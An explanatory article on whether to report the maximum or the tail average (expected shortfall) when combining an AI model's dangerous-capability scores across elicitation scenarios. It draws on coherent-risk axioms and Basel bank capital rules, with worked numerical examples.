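# Combining dangerous-capability scores from several elicitation scenarios: the maximum or the tail average

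## What is being combined, and the two rules for combining it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help someone cause serious harm. Testers give the model tasks from a hazardous field, such as breaking into a computer network or planning laboratory work on a virus, and count how many it completes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual fields: cyberattack, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, and unconstrained autonomy. The score is normally a success rate between 0 and 1, which a developer or government agency can compare with a threshold. A score above the threshold may lead to stronger safeguards, a delayed release or no release.

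However, a model seldom has a single success rate, because its score changes with a different prompt, more time, better tools or a little extra training. A careful evaluator therefore ends up with several scores for one capability but must often report one number. A simple rule is to report the maximum, which is the highest score. An alternative is the tail average, the mean of the highest few scores, which is known in finance as expected shortfall and which bank regulators use to measure trading risk. The choice of rule can determine whether a model counts as dangerous. No evaluator appears to have reported a tail average over test conditions for a dangerous capability, so the evidence on how it would behave comes from related cases in bank capital rules, ordinary benchmarks, and scores for safety or social harm.

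### Why one model has many scores

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques. Testers write prompts that push the model to break a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or set several copies of the model to criticise each other. They may also build a scaffold, a program around the model that lets it plan, use tools and act in steps. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, is also an elicitation technique. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. An elicitation scenario is one fixed set of these conditions, including the prompt, the scaffold and the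 amount of computation.

How much the score changes between scenarios depends on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the success rate of six models by 11.7 percentage points on average, with wide variation between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens produced a gain of 15.5 points when the testers told the model after each answer whether it was right and 8.3 points when they did not, an average of 11.9. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.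 The study also included a set of hacking exercises, which are closer to a dangerous capability than these ordinary benchmarks, and all ten models were still improving on them at the cap of 50 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should publish a curve of performance against computation instead of a single figure. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues more bluntly that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation applies only to one test configuration. Both are right about what to publish, but a threshold is a single number, and someone still has to decide whether the model has crossed it.

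### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Which summary makes sense depends on what the scores measure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. For propensity, frequency matters most. A chatbot that gives reckless medical advice under one prompt in fifty has a different tendency from one that gives it under all fifty, and a report that treated the two alike would mislead. For capability, a reliable success under one scenario shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, even if it fails under the other forty-nine. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance, which takes large samples to estimate, from best-case performance, which is what an agent can achieve with enough resources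 to overcome incidental failures.

Real scores reflect both capability and propensity. Suppose a model scores 0.10 under a plain prompt because it refuses most dangerous requests, while a version without the refusal training scores 0.60 (these figures are invented). If the two scores are averaged, the model's tendency to refuse lowers the measure of its ability. Casper and colleagues mention such "helpful-only" versions as one way to get closer to the worst case.

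Underestimation is also the error that evaluators worry about most. Casper and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' written safety policies, quotes one policy that prescribes elicitation to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The policy gets only half marks on this point because the developer does not show that its effort matches what an attacker would put in. If the highest score found is already too low, averaging it with lower scores makes the estimate even less accurate. This is a good argument for the maximum as long as the highest score is itself accurate, which it may not be if it rests on a handful of attempts.

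### The two rules

Suppose an evaluator tests a model under n scenarios and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If there is no reason to prefer one scenario to another, each weight is 1/n. The maximum is the highest of the n scores and doesn't depend on the weights.

The tail average needs one more choice, the tail share s: the share of the scenarios, by weight, that enters the average. (Finance states one minus this number, so a level of 97.5% is a tail share of 2.5%.) If the weights are equal and the share covers a whole number k of scenarios, the tail average is just the mean of the k highest scores, the form that Uğurlu (2014), in *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces*, derives. If the weights are unequal, or the share cuts through a scenario, the scenario at the boundary counts only in part. Rank the scores from highest to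 lowest, a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ, and list the weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ in the same order. Let k be the number of scenarios that fit completely inside the share, and let r = s − (w₁ + … + wₖ) be the part of the share left over. Then

tail average = (w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ + r·aₖ₊₁) / s

The leftover term matters because leaving it out can break one of the axioms below, subadditivity. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that this can happen with a cruder rule that averages everything at or beyond a cut-off. The problem arises when outcomes are discrete rather than smoothly distributed, as they are in a short list of test scores.

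An invented example shows what is at stake. Five equally weighted scenarios give scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80.

| Tail share | Scores that enter | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | all five (the ordinary mean) | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.80, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 0.80, and 0.50 at half its weight | 0.70 |
| 20% or less | 0.80 (the maximum) | 0.80 |

If the danger threshold is 0.70, only the maximum, 0.80, crosses it. The mean is 0.45, and the tail average at a 40% share is 0.65. A 30% share would bring the tail average exactly to the threshold, and any smaller share would take it over, so an evaluator who chooses the share after seeing the scores is also choosing the verdict. The tail average equals the mean at a 100% share and the maximum at small enough shares. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the pattern in the table holds in general, with the tail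 average never falling as the share shrinks and changing without jumps.

The tail average also depends on the scenarios' weights. Suppose the score of 0.80 came from an expensive fine-tuned version, and the evaluator cuts its weight from 0.20 to 0.10 and gives the difference to the scenario that scored 0.20. At a 40% share, the tail average becomes (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.45) / 0.40, or about 0.56, while the maximum stays at 0.80.

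### Five axioms, read in scores

Mathematicians in finance wrote axioms for judging rules of this kind, thinking of the money a bank might lose. The axioms can also be applied to scores. If an evaluator runs the same scenarios on two sets of tasks, such as finding software flaws and exploiting them, the results are two lists of scores, x and y. Adding the lists means adding the two scores for each scenario.

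- Monotonicity: if no scenario's score falls, the aggregate does not fall. A model that does at least as well under every condition never looks less dangerous.
- Translation invariance: adding the same constant to every score adds that constant to the aggregate. If a batch of easy questions lifts every scenario by five points, it lifts the reported figure by five points.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the aggregate by it. Switching from fractions to percentages changes the units and nothing else.
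- Subadditivity: the aggregate of a sum is at most the sum of the aggregates. Scenarios shared by both sets of tasks cannot give a higher figure than the two sets reported separately and added.
- Comonotonic additivity: for lists that never move in opposite directions from one scenario to another, the aggregate of the sum equals the sum of the aggregates. If the same scenarios suit both sets of tasks, adding the two reports overstates nothing.

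A rule is coherent if it satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity; *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) gives the formal definitions. Two lists are comonotonic when (xᵢ − xⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) ≥ 0 for every pair of scenarios i and j. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) treats comonotonic additivity mainly as a complement to subadditivity. An example shows how the two properties are related. Suppose x is the five scores above and y is 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 under the same five scenarios, so that scenarios with higher scores on one set of tasks have lower scores on the other. The highest combined score is 0.90, less than 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. The tail average at 40% is also 0.90, less than 0.65 + 0.55 = 1.20. If y is reversed so that both lists rise together, the highest combined score becomes 1.50 and the tail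 average becomes 1.20, each equal to the sum of the separate values.

The axioms exclude some popular rules. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017), which carried the axioms over from banks to robots, shows that the mean plus the variance fails monotonicity. For four equally likely scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, this sum is 3.75. Raising the 1 to a 2 makes the outcome worse, yet the sum falls to about 3.44. A quantile, the score that a stated share of scenarios does not exceed, fails subadditivity.

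The axioms' authority outside finance is less clear. Majumdar and Pavone start by requiring that costs be in money, and they question what a sum of costs means when a robot cannot carry out the summed tasks separately. A tester can run two sets of tasks separately, so adding their scores is harmless. Adding scores for two stages of one attack is more doubtful, because a high score for planning under one scenario and a high score for execution under another do not make a completed attack.

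Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, drop more of the finance axioms in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which studies the harm that AI agents do in use. Monotonicity carries over. Translation invariance fails because a safeguard does not remove a fixed amount of harm in the way that a deposit covers a fixed amount of loss. Positive homogeneity fails because a larger deployment can bring more than proportionate risk once human reviewers are overloaded. Neither objection applies directly to test scores, where a uniform shift or a change of units is at least well defined. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, also brings expected shortfall to AI, but applies it to losses in workflows such as a delivery chain and does not consider elicitation.

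### Coherence does not choose between them

People in finance value expected shortfall partly because it is coherent and the quantile is not. The maximum is cruder than expected shortfall, but over a fixed list of scores it also satisfies all five axioms of coherence, and the proof is short.

Let M(x) be the highest score in x. If every score in y is at least as high as the matching score in x, then the scenario that scores M(x) in x scores at least M(x) in y, so M(y) ≥ M(x), which is monotonicity. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change which scenario scores highest, so M(x) shifts or scales by the same amount. These properties are translation invariance and positive homogeneity. Every scenario i has xᵢ ≤ M(x) and yᵢ ≤ M(y), so every sum xᵢ + yᵢ, including the highest, is at most M(x) + M(y), which is subadditivity.

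Proving comonotonic additivity takes one more step, showing that comonotonic lists share a top scenario. Let i be a scenario with the highest y among those where x is highest. If another scenario j had yⱼ > yᵢ, comonotonicity would force xⱼ ≥ xᵢ. Then j would also be a top scenario for x, with a higher y than i, which contradicts the choice of i. So i is at the top of both lists. The sum x + y equals M(x) + M(y) at i, and subadditivity rules out anything higher.

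Majumdar and Pavone also list the worst case as satisfying all of these axioms. Uğurlu asserts that the maximum is not comonotonic additive, but the two lists in the four-outcome counterexample are not comonotonic, because one rises from 1 to 3 between the second and fourth outcomes while the other falls from 1 to 0.5. For the maximum, this property does depend on taking it over single scores. Wang and Ziegel show that a maximum over several tail averages is coherent but in general not comonotonic additive.

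Both rules amount to reweighting the scenarios to make the weighted average of their scores as high as possible, which is why the tail average satisfies the axioms. The maximum puts no limit on the new weights, so all the weight goes to the top-scoring scenario. The tail average caps each new weight at the old weight divided by s. With five equally weighted scenarios and s = 0.40, the cap is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50, so the two highest scores, 0.80 and 0.50, each get half the weight.

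Subadditivity holds because no single set of new weights can give x + y a higher average than the highest average for x plus the highest average for y. When the lists are comonotonic, the scenarios can be ranked in the same order for both, so the same new weights give both lists their highest average and additivity is exact. The remaining axioms hold for any weighted average with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so they also hold for the highest such average.

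### When they are the same number

The cap also determines when the two rules agree. With n equally weighted scenarios, it equals 1/(ns). If the tail share s is 1/n or less, the cap is 1 or more and restricts nothing, so the tail average equals the maximum. In that case the tail contains only the top score. If s is larger, some weight must go to the second-ranked scenario, and the tail average is lower than the maximum unless enough scenarios tie for first place to fill the share. With unequal weights, the two rules are sure to agree when the top scenario's weight is at least s.

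Wang and Ziegel give the level for expected shortfall, the tail average used in international bank rules, as 97.5%. This is a tail share of 2.5%, or one part in forty, so with 40 or fewer equally weighted scenarios the tail average equals the maximum. With 41, the two barely differ. The top scenario still carries 97.6% of the weight, and if the best two scores are 0.80 and 0.50, the tail average is 0.793. The top two scenarios don't count equally until there are 80. An evaluator with five prompts and two scaffolds has ten scenarios, so the two rules give the same score unless the tail share is above 10%.

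### What does separate them

The maximum has a property, outside the five axioms, that the tail average lacks. The property is that when two lists are combined by keeping the higher score in each scenario, the aggregate of the combined list is the higher of the two original aggregates. *Maxitive monetary risk measures* (2022) studies rules with this property. Let x again be the five scores from the example, and let y be 0.80 in the first scenario and 0.10 in the other four. At a 40% share, their tail averages are 0.65 and 0.45, but the combined list has 0.80 in two scenarios, so its tail average is 0.80. The tail average therefore depends on how many scenarios a model does well in, while the maximum depends only on the highest score. The axioms don't determine whether that breadth should count, which depends on the capability and on who might use it.

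It also depends on what the weights stand for. In finance they are probabilities, because no opponent picks the state of the market, whereas an attacker picks the prompt and the scaffold. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar correction for harm, replacing the improbability of a scenario with the resources an attacker needs to bring it about. AISI notes that malicious users differ widely in technical skill, expertise and access to computation. Those differences could in principle supply weights for a tail average. Without a basis like one of these, a weight of 1/n reflects only how many variants of each kind the evaluator happened to write.

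Adding weak scenarios can lower a tail average but not the maximum, which a new scenario can only raise or leave unchanged. Some of any rise in the maximum may be luck, because each score is estimated from a limited number of attempts, and picking the highest favours scenarios that happened to do well. McFadyen and colleagues guard against this in a related count by treating a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. Averaging over the top few scenarios also reduces the effect of luck, but it includes some scenarios that are truly weaker.

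Averaging also assumes that equal gaps between scores matter equally, so that a step from 0.50 to 0.60 is worth as much as a step from 0.70 to 0.80. Picking the highest score only requires that the scores can be ranked. The equal-gap assumption may be fair for a success rate on a fixed set of tasks, but it is much harder to defend for a severity rating from one to five.

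## Bank capital rules: the highest tail average across stress periods

Money has a fixed unit, which severity ratings lack, and the people who proposed the axioms were measuring money. A bank that trades must hold capital, its own funds that can absorb losses, and a regulator needs a rule that turns a range of possible losses into one required amount. For capital, translation invariance simply means that a loss certain to be 10 larger requires 10 more capital. Regulators' current rule has the same structure as the evaluator's problem, with several sets of conditions, many results under each, and one final figure. To reach that figure, the rule averages at some steps and takes a maximum at others.

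### Why the quantile lost favour

The older standard for trading risk was value-at-risk, which is a quantile. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed the four properties that define coherence and compared existing methods with them, including quantiles and the margin rules of exchanges. An example with two loans shows how the quantile fails. Suppose each loan loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise, and the defaults are independent. Each loan has a 95% quantile of 0, because it loses nothing with probability 96%. Together they lose nothing with probability only 0.96², or 92.16%, so their joint 95% quantile is 100. A bank could therefore reduce its capital requirement from 100 to 0 by putting the loans in separate subsidiaries.

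The tail average at a 5% share does not allow this. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% in which it defaults and 1% in which it does not, so the tail average is (0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, both loans default with probability 0.16% and exactly one defaults with probability 7.68%. The worst 5% includes all the outcomes with two defaults and 4.84 percentage points of those with one. The tail average is therefore (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2, well below the two loans' combined 160.

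| Rule | One loan | Two separate figures added | Two independent loans | Two loans that always default together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tail average, 5% share | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |
| Maximum | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The last column is the strongest evidence against the quantile. If the two borrowers always default together, the bank has made one large bet instead of two smaller ones, yet its quantile falls from 100 to 0. The tail average rises to 160, exactly the sum of the separate figures, as comonotonic additivity requires. Nagaraj and Lee find a similar loss of diversification in fleets of AI agents that share a foundation model, where the common exposure keeps expected shortfall above a certain level however large the fleet grows.

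The maximum is also subadditive here, but it doesn't lower the capital requirement when a bank spreads its risk. A bank under that rule would need capital equal to everything it had lent. This is a good reason for finance to use a less strict measure than the maximum over outcomes, but it mostly doesn't apply to capability tests, because nobody sets money aside against a score. An overcautious score leads instead to an unnecessary safeguard or a delayed release.

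*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, uses theory and simulations to show that the quantile is subadditive in most practical applications. It concludes that coherence alone does not justify adopting a more complicated measure. The loan example is an unfavourable case for the quantile because the loss is rare and all-or-nothing, so it can fall just beyond the cut-off. Rare successes at a dangerous task are more like those loans than like daily share prices. If a model completes an attack in 4% of its runs, the 95% quantile of its scores is zero.

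Subadditivity is also easier to defend for a book of trades than for whole companies. If two banks are separate, one can fail without reducing the other's capital, but a merger removes that protection.

### The calculation, step by step

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* is the international standard for banks that calculate market-risk capital with their own models. The version in the Basel Framework at the end of August 2026 took effect on 1 January 2023 and has the same main parameters that Wang and Ziegel described in 2018. Committee standards bind a bank only once its jurisdiction adopts them, and *The Tower of Basel III*, a comparison by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, describes implementation across the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented.

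A bank first calculates what its current portfolio would have gained or lost under past market movements. The basic horizon is ten trading days, with longer horizons, up to 120 days, for assets that are harder to sell. One year of data gives about 250 results. The standard sets the level at 97.5%, so the tail is the worst 2.5% of results, or 6.25 out of 250. In its simplest form, the tail average is the weighted mean of the seven worst results, with the mildest of the seven given a quarter of the weight of each of the others.

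The level also keeps the new rule close to the old one, which used a 99% quantile. Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2026) note in *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* that the two measures are nearly equal for normally distributed losses, at about 2.33 standard deviations for the old measure and 2.34 for the new. They differ more when large losses are more common than the normal distribution implies.

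The bank then puts the tail average through several more steps, shown here with invented amounts.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tail average in the worst 12-month period, using only risk factors with a long price history | given | 90 |
| Scale up for the factors left out: today's tail average with all factors, divided by today's with the long-history factors | 90 × (60 / 50) | 108 |
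| Do the same for each broad class of risk separately and add the results | given | 150 |
| Mix the whole-portfolio figure and the sum half and half | 0.5 × 108 + 0.5 × 150 | 129 |
| Take the higher of the latest figure and 1.5 times the 60-day average | max(129, 1.5 × 120) | 180 |

The search for the worst year must go back at least to 2007, so that it includes the financial crisis. Many instruments traded today have no prices from that time, so the bank uses a reduced set of risk factors. Over the preceding 12 weeks, the tail average from the reduced set must average at least 75% of the tail average from the full set. The scaling ratio cannot be less than 1, so adjusting for the omitted factors can only raise the figure.

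In the third step, the bank calculates a tail average for each of five classes (interest rates, shares, foreign exchange, commodities and credit spreads), holding the other factors constant. It then adds the five, which allows no diversification between them. By subadditivity, the sum is at least as high as the figure for the whole portfolio, and by comonotonic additivity, the two are equal when the classes all move together. The sum is therefore the worst value under any pattern of dependence between the classes. The half-and-half mix averages this worst case with the figure from the bank's own model of how the classes move together. Wang and Ziegel interpret the mix as protection against overly optimistic assumptions about diversification.

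The maximum over periods goes around all of this. In its guidance on the standard, the Basel Committee tells banks to choose the stress period that makes the mixed figure as high as possible, and to use the same period for every class. If the scaling ratio is 1, the quantity before the last step is

max over 12-month periods P of [0.5 × T_P(whole portfolio) + 0.5 × (T_P(class 1) + … + T_P(class 5))]

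where T_P is the tail average over the results from period P. Inside a period, the rule averages, and the bank must give every observation equal weight. Across periods it takes the highest figure. This division makes sense because the days in a year come with frequencies, whereas nobody knows how likely 2008 is to repeat itself. Repeated runs of one scaffold likewise have a success rate, while the attacker's choice of scaffold has no known frequency.

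Where a risk factor has too little price data to model, the standard requires the bank to set capital from a stress scenario, or from the maximum possible loss if its supervisor accepts no scenario. For default risk, the standard still uses a quantile, at 99.9% over one year. The lowest default probability a bank may assume is 0.03%. Four independent borrowers at that floor would each have a quantile of zero, but the probability that at least one defaults is 0.12%, so the group's quantile would be positive. The required model includes correlations between defaults, so this example illustrates this weakness of quantiles but doesn't estimate its size.

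Exchanges use a simpler rule. Wang and Ziegel describe the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's margin system, which relies on the maximum loss over a list of specified hypothetical scenarios. This is the closest equivalent in finance to taking the highest score over a list of elicitation scenarios.

The last step of the Basel calculation can break the translation invariance axiom. When the 1.5 multiplier applies, a guaranteed extra loss of 10 on every day eventually raises the capital requirement by 15 instead of 10. A scaling ratio above 1 also breaks the axiom. Regulators accept this as a safety margin. A developer could also multiply a score by 1.5 to allow for weak elicitation, but a success rate of 0.70 would become 1.05, and a success rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the danger threshold would be a better way to allow for weak elicitation.

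### What the worst year adds

Wang and Ziegel tested the stress-period step on two small portfolios, one of Apple and Walmart shares and one of BMW and Siemens shares. For each day, they calculated the tail average over the past year and compared it with the highest one-year tail average in roughly the past ten years. The past-year average moved between 2% and 9% of the portfolio's value, while the maximum stayed between 6% and 9%. Just before the 2007 crisis, the past-year average was low, so capital based on it would have been seriously inadequate and would then have risen sharply once losses began. Capital based on the maximum would have risen only moderately.

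Part of that stability comes from single events that can keep the maximum high for years. The US portfolio's maximum stayed high until 1998, about when the stock market crash of 19 October 1987 dropped out of the ten-year window. The comparison also used 2,251 one-year windows, each starting one day after the last, so the maximum rests on far fewer separate episodes than that number suggests. The same is true of an evaluator's list of 2,000 prompts if most of them are small edits of one another.

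### A scenario as a distribution

Wang and Ziegel define a scenario as a probability distribution over outcomes, whereas each scenario in the five-score example above produced one number. A bank's scenario might be "a year like 2008", which makes some losses likely and others rare. An evaluator's might be a particular prompt, scaffold and token budget, with the individual runs or tasks as outcomes. A rule in this framework may depend only on how the losses are distributed under each scenario, so two portfolios whose loss distributions match under every scenario on the list get the same figure.

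One overall distribution is not always enough to judge a risk. Wang and Ziegel observe that a lottery ticket and an insurance policy can have the same distribution of gains and losses, yet owning one is very different from owning the other. Similarly, a regulator cares whether a bank's large loss occurs in an ordinary month or during a crisis.

The theory of coherence already included distributions of this kind. Artzner and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, every coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of distributions, just as the maximum and the tail average are the highest averages over sets of weights. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* adds that a risk manager needs to know the highest expectation, not which distribution attains it. Checking a capability threshold also requires only the value, but a developer who wants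 to block the attack needs to know which scenario produced it.

### Four ways to combine tail averages

Wang and Ziegel study four ways to extend expected shortfall to a list of scenarios that each have their own distribution.

Max-ES is the highest of the scenarios' tail averages, and Average-ES is their mean. Integral Max-ES is the tail average of a composite made up of the highest of the scenarios' best results, the highest of their second-best results, and so on. Replicated Max-ES is the tail average of the results obtained by repeatedly running each scenario once, independently, and keeping the best result each time.

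Suppose a model has ten equally likely runs under each of two scaffolds, and each run's score is the share of an attack it completes. The model scores 0.90 once and 0.30 nine times with scaffold A, and 0.75 twice and 0.30 eight times with scaffold B. At a 30% tail share, the tail average is the mean of the three highest scores, which is (0.90 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.50 for A and (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.60 for B.

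| Rule | Figure in the example | Coherent | Comonotonic additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-ES | 0.55 | yes | yes |
| Max-ES | 0.60 | yes | not in general |
| Integral Max-ES | 0.65 | not in general | yes |
| Replicated Max-ES | 0.77 | yes | yes |

The integral version is (0.90 + 0.75 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.65. For the replicated version, the better of two runs scores 0.90 with probability 0.10, 0.75 with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and 0.30 the rest of the time. The top 30% averages (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.30) / 0.30 = 0.77. Wang and Ziegel prove that the four rules always come in this order, from Average-ES (lowest) to replicated Max-ES (highest), although they can tie.

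Replicated Max-ES has both properties, and it describes a recognisable kind of attacker who tries every scaffold once and keeps the best result. This fits tasks where success is obvious, such as getting into a server. It fits planning laboratory work less well, because a novice may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one. Max-ES, by contrast, describes an attacker who settles on one scaffold and keeps using it.

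Integral Max-ES is harder to interpret, and it can fail subadditivity. Suppose two scaffolds have two equally likely runs each, and the tail share is 100%, so the tail average is an ordinary mean. On finding software flaws, the scores are (1, 0) under both scaffolds. On exploiting them, the scores are (0, 1) under the first scaffold and (1, 0) under the second. Each skill separately gets 0.5. Adding the two skills' scores run by run gives (1, 1) under the first scaffold and (2, 0) under the second. Taking the higher score at each rank then gives (2, 1), with a mean of 1.5. This is more than 0.5 + 0.5 because the composite takes its best run from the second scaffold and its worst run from the first, a combination that neither scaffold produces.

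The choice is partly about whether to calculate the risk figures before or after combining the distributions. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (Mao, Wang and Wu, 2023) compares calculating a figure for each distribution and taking the highest, as Basel does, with building one cautious distribution and calculating its figure. The second method never gives a lower answer, provided the risk measure respects the ordering used to build the cautious distribution. It also produces a distribution that an analyst can use for simulations or with other risk measures. Integral Max-ES is an example of this second method. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction in decision theory and considers both orders equally compelling as concepts. For capability tests, the first method has a practical advantage because a reader can trace the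 reported figure to a scenario that someone ran.

Wang and Ziegel also show that if no outcome can occur under more than one scenario, every coherent rule in their framework is a maximum over weighted averages of tail averages, possibly with different tail shares. Test runs meet this condition, since each run belongs to one scenario. An evaluator can therefore build any coherent rule in the framework using Basel's two operations, averaging and maximising.

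### Why separate maxima can add up to too much

Max-ES loses comonotonic additivity because two quantities can rise and fall together and still reach their highest averages under different scenarios. For example, an attempted attack might have three possible outcomes: the model achieves nothing, completes only the opening stage, or completes the whole attack. Let X = (0, 0, 1) record success at the whole attack and Y = (0, 1, 1) record success at the opening stage. X and Y are comonotonic because neither falls as the other rises. The outcomes have probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) under one scaffold and (0, 0.8, 0.2) under another.

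| | Mean of X | Mean of Y | Mean of X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scaffold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Second scaffold | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The separate maxima add up to 1.5, but the maximum for X + Y is 1.2. The first scaffold gives the higher result for the whole attack and the second for the opening stage, so no single scaffold gives both maxima. The earlier proof that the plain maximum is comonotonic additive relied on the two lists having to share a top scenario. Here each scenario contributes an average over several outcomes, and the two averages can rank the scenarios differently.

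The table uses ordinary means, which are tail averages at a 100% share. A general construction by Wang and Ziegel shows that the problem remains at small shares. For example, suppose the whole attack succeeds in 2% of runs under the first scaffold and 1% under the second, while the opening stage succeeds in 3% and 4%. At a 5% share, the tail averages are 0.4 and 0.2 for the whole attack, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the opening stage. The separate maxima, 0.4 and 0.8, sum to 1.2, but the tail average of the combined score is 1.0 under either scaffold.

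Taking the maximum of quantiles across scenarios would avoid this. When two quantities are comonotonic, each is an increasing function of their sum, so the scenario with the highest quantile for the sum also has the highest quantile for each part. But this rule, which Wang and Ziegel call Max-VaR, fails again in the two-loan example.

For an evaluator whose scenarios each yield many runs or tasks, averaging within scenarios and maximising across them is coherent. This method loses comonotonic additivity, but that seems a minor drawback. The gap between 1.5 and 1.2 arises because the model cannot do its best on both measures under one scaffold. Evaluators should therefore not add up headline figures for separate skills, each from its own best scenario, as if one attacker could have them all at once. To get a combined score, they should first combine the skills within each scenario and then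 take the maximum. Basel's requirement of one stress period for all five classes has the same effect.

Max-ES can also be less cautious than pooling every run and taking one tail average. In an example from Wang and Ziegel, rescaled here to scores between 0 and 1, one scaffold scores 0.50 on all four of its runs and another scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the tail is the top 50% of runs, both scaffolds have a tail average of 0.50, so Max-ES is 0.50. The top half of the eight pooled runs is 1, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, which averages 0.625. In Wang and Ziegel's market data, Max-ES was almost always higher than the pooled tail average, but an evaluator should still say whether a reported tail average comes from runs within a scenario or from all runs together.

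### Whether estimates from small samples keep the axioms

The theorems so far assume known distributions, but banks and evaluators have only samples. In *Coherent estimation of risk measures*, Aichele, Cialenco and colleagues (2025) apply the axioms directly to the estimator, the formula that turns a sample into a figure, and show that a coherent measure can have estimators that are not coherent. They call a formula a coherent risk estimator if it satisfies the axioms for every possible sample of a given size.

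Their characterisation uses results ranked from worst to best, which for test scores means from highest to lowest. A formula that is coherent and comonotonic additive, and ignores which observation produced which result, must be a weighted average of the ranked results, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and never increase down the ranking. Every such average also meets these conditions, including the maximum and the tail average. For the scores 0.80, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 used earlier, weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0 would also qualify and give 0.64. The five axioms therefore allow many rules between the mean and the maximum.

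The quantile fails the check because it gives weight to results just inside the extreme but none to the extreme itself. Some expected-shortfall formulas also fail. Aichele and colleagues examined six from a European Banking Authority catalogue. With 250 observations and a 2.5% share, three of them had weights that added up to 1.083, 1.167 and 1.080, so a guaranteed extra loss of 100 would raise the estimate by as much as 116.7. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 makes these formulas satisfy the axioms and lowers their estimates by 7.7%, 14.3% and 7.4%. Another common method, which fits a curve to the extreme losses and extrapolates from it, can violate subadditivity.

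Those three formulas put extra weight on the worst observed loss because a year of data seldom contains the worst loss that could occur. After rescaling, the most conservative of the six gives 29.5% of the weight to the single worst result, compared with 16% in the plain tail average. Capability evaluators have the same problem when their best scenario falls short of what a determined attacker would find. However, no coherent rule of this kind can give a result above the highest observed score, so changing the weights alone cannot correct for a missing worse scenario.

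Another of the six formulas averages exactly the six worst results and drops the quarter of the seventh-worst. It passes the check because it fixes the number of results in advance. The cut-off rule that Acerbi and Tasche criticised fails because the number of results it includes depends on ties in the data.

Averaging a fixed number of top scores causes another problem when the sample changes size. *Coherent risk from finite models* (2026) gives the condition for coherent estimators at all sample sizes to come from one underlying coherent measure. The condition amounts to requiring that the figure stay the same when every observation is repeated the same number of times. The maximum and the tail average at a fixed share meet this condition, but the mean of the top two scores does not. For the five scores above, that mean is 0.65. If the evaluator enters every scenario twice, the top two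 scores are both 0.80, so the mean rises to 0.80 with no new information. An evaluator who reports a tail average should therefore fix the share of scenarios rather than the number.

A formula can pass all these checks and still give a poor estimate. Banks usually build a year of ten-day results by moving the ten-day window forward one day at a time, so neighbouring results share nine of their ten days. Aichele and colleagues simulated this practice and tested it on twelve market risk factors and 99 share portfolios. The overlap pushed estimates of expected shortfall downward, and giving more weight to the worst results reduced the error without removing it. In the market data, the tail share at which the estimated capital covered later losses should have been 2.5%, but the median was roughly double that. All six formulas had this problem, although they are coherent after rescaling, because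 the axioms concern how a formula responds to the numbers it receives, not whether 250 overlapping results contain as much information as 250 independent ones.

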